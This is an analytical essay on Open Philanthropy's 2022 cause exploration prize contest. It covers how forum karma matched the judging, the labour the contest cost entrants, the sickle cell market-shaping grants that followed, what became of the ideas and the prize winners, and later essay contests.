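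The last column shows the average expected by chance, given that the judges recognised 24 of about 151 entries. Someone picking ten at random would find two or more of the four major winners only about 2% of the time, so both methods did much better than guessing. The gap between the two methods means very little, because it is only two essays and the traders were betting on the major prizes, not on honorable mentions.

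The two methods weren't independent either, because traders could see the karma scores. Chen thought most of the market's information might have come from those scores. Young and Nankivell (2022) listed the market's leading entries in *Forum ranking system prototype* a few days before the results, hoping to show readers which were worth reading. A commenter noticed that the three posts with the most votes also had the three highest market prices. The list was compiled in a hurry and left some entries out, but the judges later recognised six of its 12 essays. An essay on governance design that was at or near the top won nothing.

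Chen posted the karma comparison after the results were out and didn't say when he had recorded the scores. If he recorded them that day, some votes may have come from readers who had just learned which essays had won. His figure of nine out of ten is also sensitive to small changes in votes. It had fallen to eight by April 2025 and to seven by April 2026, as later votes changed the order of the middle-ranked essays. In the most recent count, an unrecognised essay on crime reduction is tenth with 77 points and a commended one on war between the United States and China is eleventh with 76.

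Servello listed several possible reasons for the match. The judges might have taken votes into account, or voters and judges might have applied the same criteria. Karma might have been a proxy for something else, such as good timing, a familiar topic or real quality. The match might also have been due to chance.

Given the table, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Direct influence doesn't fit the major prizes well, because the sickle cell essay won $15,000 and has only 28 points, fewer than about 30 entries that won nothing, including Servello's own. The judges also commended an essay on tobacco harm reduction that has 17 points. Even on Chen's count, 15 of the 24 recognised essays were outside the top ten by karma. It's harder to rule out some influence on the honorable mentions. But the simplest explanation is that forum readers and Open Philanthropy's staff both like careful, quantitative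 essays that are frank about uncertainty. If so, their agreement is only weak evidence that the chosen causes were the best, since two groups with the same tastes can overlook the same things.

Timing probably affected scores too. More than 20 entries appeared on August 11, the day of the deadline, and dozens more followed as Open Philanthropy posted essays on their authors' behalf. The EA Forum added a note reminding anyone who felt there were "way too many submissions" that they could hide or play down posts with the contest's tag. Bansal's essay came out two months before this rush and the sickle cell essay came out during it, so the gap between their scores (270 against 28) partly reflects how many people were still reading. But one late entry still did well. The commended essay on family planning went up just after midnight on August 12 and has 100 points.

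### How much work the contest took

In a comment on Wildeford's post, Erich Grunewald tried to estimate the labour behind the contest. He assumed 143 entries that took an average of 27 hours to research and write and 1.4 hours to judge:

143 × (27 + 1.4) ≈ 4,060 hours,

or about two years of full-time work, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 3.6 years. Entrants did about 95% of it. Grunewald wasn't arguing that the contest had been a mistake. He wanted to point out a cost that is easy to miss when the organiser isn't the one doing most of the work.

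Grunewald called his inputs off-the-cuff guesses, but his estimate of 27 hours looks reasonable compared with the roughly 20 that Bansal spent on research. InnoCentive solvers in Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey averaged 43 hours (112 for winners and 33 for the rest), though some of their problems required laboratory work. The judging figure is more doubtful, and Grunewald thought he might be "wildly underestimating" it. His total of 200 hours is only five weeks' work for one person, and independent review normally means several people read the same essay.

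On these numbers, the prize money of a little over $100,000 comes to about $27 for each hour of writing. But the four major winners took $70,000 of that, and everyone else averaged around $9 an hour. An entrant who received only the participation award earned about $7.40 an hour. Open Philanthropy bought two years of research cheaply because most entrants worked for very little. Some may not have minded, since they also got a deadline, an audience and a chance to impress a possible employer.

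Most of the people who replied to Grunewald were untroubled. One reader thought two years of work was fine for something as important as finding new causes. Guy Raveh argued that a crowd is better than one researcher working for two years, because it finishes sooner and brings more points of view. He also argued that many of the essays would be useful later even if Open Philanthropy never acted on them. Jakob added that it's hard to get so many semi-informed opinions so quickly in any other way. He thought even the networks of experts that some companies can call on were less agile.

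The point about speed is plainly right, and Grunewald had conceded it himself. The argument from diversity also has some merit. Only a handful of topics, such as family planning and antimicrobial resistance, attracted more than one essay, though entrants working separately could have repeated each other far more. But a crowd can't easily go deeper. A researcher with two years could have dropped the weak ideas after a week and spent months on the strong ones, while each idea in the contest got roughly 27 hours.

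## What became of the ideas and their authors?

A reader of Open Philanthropy's results post asked what would happen next with the ideas in the essays. The organisation has said very little about this in public. Berger's annual review, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, gave the contest one sentence, which reported awards to more than 150 applicants. It drew no lessons from the contest, although it called another open competition that year, the $150 million Regranting Challenge for teams at other grantmakers, a success. Anyone who wants to know what the contest led to has to piece it together from grant records, staff biographies and charities' announcements. These are fairly good evidence of what happened afterwards, but much weaker evidence that the contest caused it.

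Open Philanthropy's finances also worsened while its staff were reading the essays. Berger reported that its available assets lost almost half their value over 2022, and it gave GiveWell's recommended charities $350 million that year instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned. After the funding bar passed 2,000x in 2023, none of the programmes in the essays on violence and sickle cell disease had a high enough estimated return to meet it. Some ideas may have gone unfunded because there was less money, so a short list of resulting grants is weaker evidence of the essays' quality than it would have been in a normal year.

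### The sickle cell grants

Among the winning causes, sickle cell disease has the later grants that look most like what the essay proposed. *Sickle Cell Disease*, the anonymous prize entry, suggested that a new donor use its influence in a neglected market to negotiate discounts, backed by guaranteed volumes, on diagnostic tests and on hydroxyurea, a drug that reduces painful crises. As a precedent, the author cited HIV self-tests, for which the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), a global health charity, had helped negotiate a price below $1, half that of the most commonly used test.

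Open Philanthropy later gave CHAI $204,332 to scope this kind of work, known as market shaping, for the diagnosis and treatment of children with sickle cell disease. This appears to be the October 2023 support mentioned in Good Ventures' *Clinton Health Access Initiative — Sickle Cell Disease Market Shaping* (2024), which records a grant a year later of $8 million over three years.

In *CHAI secures three-year, US$8 million grant from Open Philanthropy* (2024), the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) said it wanted to cut the cost of diagnosis by at least 25% and to make quality-assured hydroxyurea no more expensive than versions without that assurance. It beat the first target within seven months. *CHAI secures price reduction for sickle cell disease diagnosis* (2025) reports that Silver Lake Research agreed to sell its HemoTypeSC rapid test for $1, before shipping. The prize essay had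 named this test as one of three suitable products and put the lowest price at about $2. Four days after announcing the test's new price, CHAI announced in *Breaking through barriers* (2025) that Qilu Pharmaceutical would also supply hydroxyurea at "significantly reduced prices", but didn't give a figure. About 12,000 people could get the drug in the first year.

A $1 test makes screening cheaper, but not by enough to support the essay's own cost estimate. The 2016 model allowed $9.90 to screen each child, about half of it for laboratory supplies, equipment and transport and the rest for staff and premises. If the new test replaces the first half, screening a child costs about $6, and the average for the whole programme falls from $184 to about $140 per DALY, a return of roughly 710x. Simpler tests might also save staff time, which would lower the cost further.

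The $8 million grant can still be a good one, because CHAI doesn't have to pay for the whole programme. It negotiates prices and helps the governments of Ghana, India and Nigeria to screen and treat children, and those governments can carry much of the cost. CHAI's current *Sickle Cell Disease* page gives a target of 1.2 million children screened by the end of 2027. To meet a bar of 2,000x at $100,000 per DALY, the grant would have to avert

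$8 million × 2,000 ÷ $100,000 = 160,000 DALYs,

or about 3,100 child deaths at 51 DALYs each.

The number of deaths the screening could prevent depends on how many of the children have the disease. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) says about 4% of births in sub-Saharan Africa are affected. That looks too high, because even if all of the 515,000 affected births a year that CHAI counts worldwide were in the region, they would be only a little over 1% of its roughly 40 million births. At 1%, screening 1.2 million children would find 12,000 with the disease, of whom 6,000 to 10,800 would otherwise die before the age of five. The grant would have to prevent between about 30% and 50% of those deaths. This seems possible if the children who test positive get penicillin, vaccines and follow-up care. But the calculation credits the grant with everything the governments' spending achieves,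 and CHAI has not yet reported reaching the target of 1.2 million children.

It is unclear whether the contest led to any of this. Neither the grant records nor CHAI's announcements mention the essay, and no other public document seems to credit it. The evidence for a connection is circumstantial. Open Philanthropy paid for the scoping work 13 months after awarding the prize, about as long as one would expect a staff investigation to take, and the grants cover the same two products and negotiating strategy as the essay proposed. CHAI also calls the $8 million the first major donor investment aimed at making sickle cell care affordable, so Open Philanthropy wasn't simply following other funders.

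But the idea could have reached Open Philanthropy in several other ways. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had already given CHAI $10.4 million, on GiveWell's recommendation, for an incubator that looks for cost-effective health programmes. CHAI's new chief executive, Neil Buddy Shah, had just come from a senior job at GiveWell. Open Philanthropy had also hired two program officers for global health research and development, and Berger described making products more affordable as part of their work, so they might well have found sickle cell disease themselves. The anonymous author's employer could also have been making the same case directly.

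The essay probably helped, if only by giving the staff a well-organised summary at the right time. Counting the full $8 million as a result of the contest would overstate the contest's effect.

Others were acting on sickle cell disease too. Uganda began mandatory nationwide screening of newborns in February 2026, according to *Breakthrough sickle cell gene therapy a distant hope in Africa* (2026), a SciDev.Net news report. Uganda is not one of the three countries where CHAI describes using the grant to support screening.

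### Other grants and new programmes

Open Philanthropy also funded shareholder activism, giving the Accountability Board $10,324,603 over three years to press companies, as an investor, to carry out their pledges faster. The contest probably did not prompt this grant. The money came from the farm animal welfare programme, which had existed for years and had its own specialists. Berger also listed the grant among those of 2022, so Open Philanthropy decided on it at most a few months after the contest, and perhaps before Behmer won a prize. The grant does show that staff found the method promising for animals, despite the poor record on animal welfare that Behmer had reported.

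No comparable grant seems to have followed for violence against women and girls or for the effects of organophosphates on unborn children. Open Philanthropy's closest funding to the pesticide proposal is for suicide prevention. Bans on the most dangerous pesticides can serve both purposes, since some pesticides used in suicides are organophosphates. But a funder trying to prevent poisonings would target the pesticides that kill most often, which may not be the ones pregnant women absorb most.

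Suicide prevention is part of Global Public Health Policy, a programme that Open Philanthropy launched in 2023. The team that ran the contest also researched this programme, which makes it the most obvious one to trace to the contest, but Open Philanthropy said in a job advertisement that it had based the programme on the team's research, and listed the contest separately as a project of the year before. The programme's subjects support that account. They are South Asian air quality, lead exposure, alcohol policy and suicide prevention, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter, and the staff were familiar with air quality, lead and pesticide suicides before the contest. Smith became one of the three people overseeing the programme's grants, so what he learned from reading the essays may have had some influence that nobody wrote down.

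The timing is wrong for the prizes to have led to most of the other additions. Berger had hoped to start three new focus areas in 2022 and hired people for two, innovation policy and global health research and development. Open Philanthropy attributed the global health area to its team's research and early grants. Coefficient Giving dates its forecasting programme to early 2024, but none of the 24 recognised essays proposed forecasting as a cause. There is also now an Abundance & Growth programme, where Matt Clancy is a senior program officer, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter. Two of the commended essays were about improving scientific research, which is close to Clancy's field, but Clancy was already leading the innovation work in 2022.

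Gertler and Smith also hoped that the essays would improve Open Philanthropy's thinking on how to measure impact. This is the hardest aim to check, because an essay can change how a staff member weighs happiness against income without any public record of it. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have credited any entry with changing its methods. In the annual review, Berger listed several pieces of staff research on related questions, such as how mental healthcare benefits people other than the patient, but didn't connect them with the essays.

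### Jobs

The prizes had clearer success in recruitment. Ben Stewart, who won the top prize, joined Open Philanthropy in September 2023, a year after the results. According to his staff biography at Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, he was a research fellow on the team that compares causes within global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and dangerous AI. He later moved to Longview as an AI program officer.

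Stewart went to a different part of Open Philanthropy from the one that ran the contest, and then to a subject his essay hadn't covered. The move makes some sense because the team was new and most of its members had themselves been working on global health and wellbeing less than a year earlier. The contest had also tested whether someone could compare causes on limited evidence and explain the result to a generalist, a skill that is useful in other subjects.

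It is hard to know how much the prize helped Stewart get the job. Stewart had a medical degree, had done freelance research for several organisations close to effective altruism, and had been through the training programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. Someone with that background could have applied for the job and got it without the prize. But Longview's biography mentions the prize, so it had at least some value as a credential.

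### What other people did with the ideas

The violence essay's influence is easier to trace outside Open Philanthropy, mostly because Bansal kept working on the subject. He wrote a longer follow-up with a new cost-effectiveness model comparing four ways of preventing violence. The last column below converts his results to the scale of the funding bar.

| Approach | Cost per violence-free year | Cost per DALY averted | Return |
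|---|---|---|---|
| Radio or television drama | $11 | $13 | 7,700x |
| Community activism | $150 | $180 | 560x |
| Social programmes added to loans or cash transfers | $145 | $180 | 560x |
| Self-defence training | $215 | $260 | 380x |

The follow-up used seven studies of community programmes and put the programmes' cost at two to four times the $50 to $80 per DALY that Bansal had first thought reasonable. The programmes therefore fall well short of even the old bar. A violence-free year is also worth less in the new model, at about 0.83 DALYs ($150 ÷ $180), down from the 2.5 that a forum reader had questioned. Bansal nevertheless became more convinced that funders should invest in the area.

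The estimate for drama is very high but rests on little evidence. One randomised trial found that a drama reduced violence by 25%, while studies of other media campaigns on related behaviour generally found reductions of 3% to 5%. Bansal assumed 7%, discounted this figure further for weaknesses in the evidence, and recommended a proper trial before anyone relied on the result.

A trial much like that one is now under way. In 2024, Charity Entrepreneurship helped to start NOVAH (short for No Violence at Home), which has broadcast two seasons of a radio drama in Rwanda and is testing the second in a randomised trial with 2,400 couples. Bansal had called for both new charities and a trial of this kind, so the contest may have influenced NOVAH, but without an account from the founders this is only a reasonable guess. The idea could have come from elsewhere, because Charity Entrepreneurship does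 its own research into charity ideas and another group was already running a trial of a radio campaign in Tanzania when Bansal wrote.

Bansal helped manage a fund for women and girls at The Life You Can Save, an organisation that recommends charities to donors. In November 2023, he announced that the fund was adding charities that prevent violence, including CEDOVIP, a Ugandan organisation that runs the kind of community programme he had recommended. A commenter worried that a donation to CEDOVIP as a whole might pay for less proven work, and suggested letting donors restrict their money to the tested programme.

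Behmer's idea also interested animal charities. Animal Ask, which researches what such charities should campaign for, published a favourable report on shareholder activism that cites Behmer's earlier writing and that he reviewed. Animal Ask warned that a badly prepared campaign can shut other groups out of the same issue, because a US shareholder resolution needs 5% of the vote before anyone can put it forward again the next year, then 15%, then 25%. The group also noted that Carl Icahn owned only 200 shares in McDonald's, worth about $50,000, which makes his defeat there a little less discouraging.

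Sarah Eustis-Guthrie and Ben Williamson, who wrote the commended family planning essay, also ran the Maternal Health Initiative, a charity that worked with health providers in Ghana to offer contraceptive counselling to new mothers. They were setting it up through Charity Entrepreneurship at around the time of the contest, so the charity more likely led to the essay than the other way round. They closed it in 2024, after their pilots and a second look at the research persuaded them that counselling women soon after birth was less cost-effective than they had hoped, although the published evidence had seemed to favour it.

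### Later contests

When Smith announced the winners, he called the contest a trial and said the staff didn't know if or when they would repeat it. They apparently haven't, though Longview's biography of Stewart describes the prize as "inaugural".

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), a small group that looks for new causes, ran a similar contest the next summer. People could name a cause without having to justify it (Tan, 2023, *Cause Exploration Contest*). CEARCH offered $300 for the best cause not already on its list and $700 for the best new method of finding causes, a total of $1,000, compared with around $106,000 for Open Philanthropy's contest.

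With this design, nobody has to do days of work for very little money, which was one of the problems with the original. Instead, the organiser gets a list of names and has to do all the research. The larger prize for methods also makes sense, because a good method can turn up many causes. CEARCH did keep one of the less attractive features of Open Philanthropy's contest, its legal terms, which Tan had adapted with a lawyer's help. A reader was baffled to find ten pages of rules for such a small contest, including a requirement that entrants have internet access.

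In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran another essay contest, the AI Worldviews Contest, which asked for arguments that might change its staff's minds about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft reported 135 submissions and six prizes worth $225,000 in total, with nothing for the other entrants. He had worried beforehand that most essays would come from people who already shared the staff's basic outlook, and that judges might miss a very good point argued in an unfamiliar style. The organisers considered outside judges but decided against them because they wanted to know what would persuade their own staff. Asked afterwards about the winning essays, Schukraft said that as a group they hadn't changed the judges' views very much.
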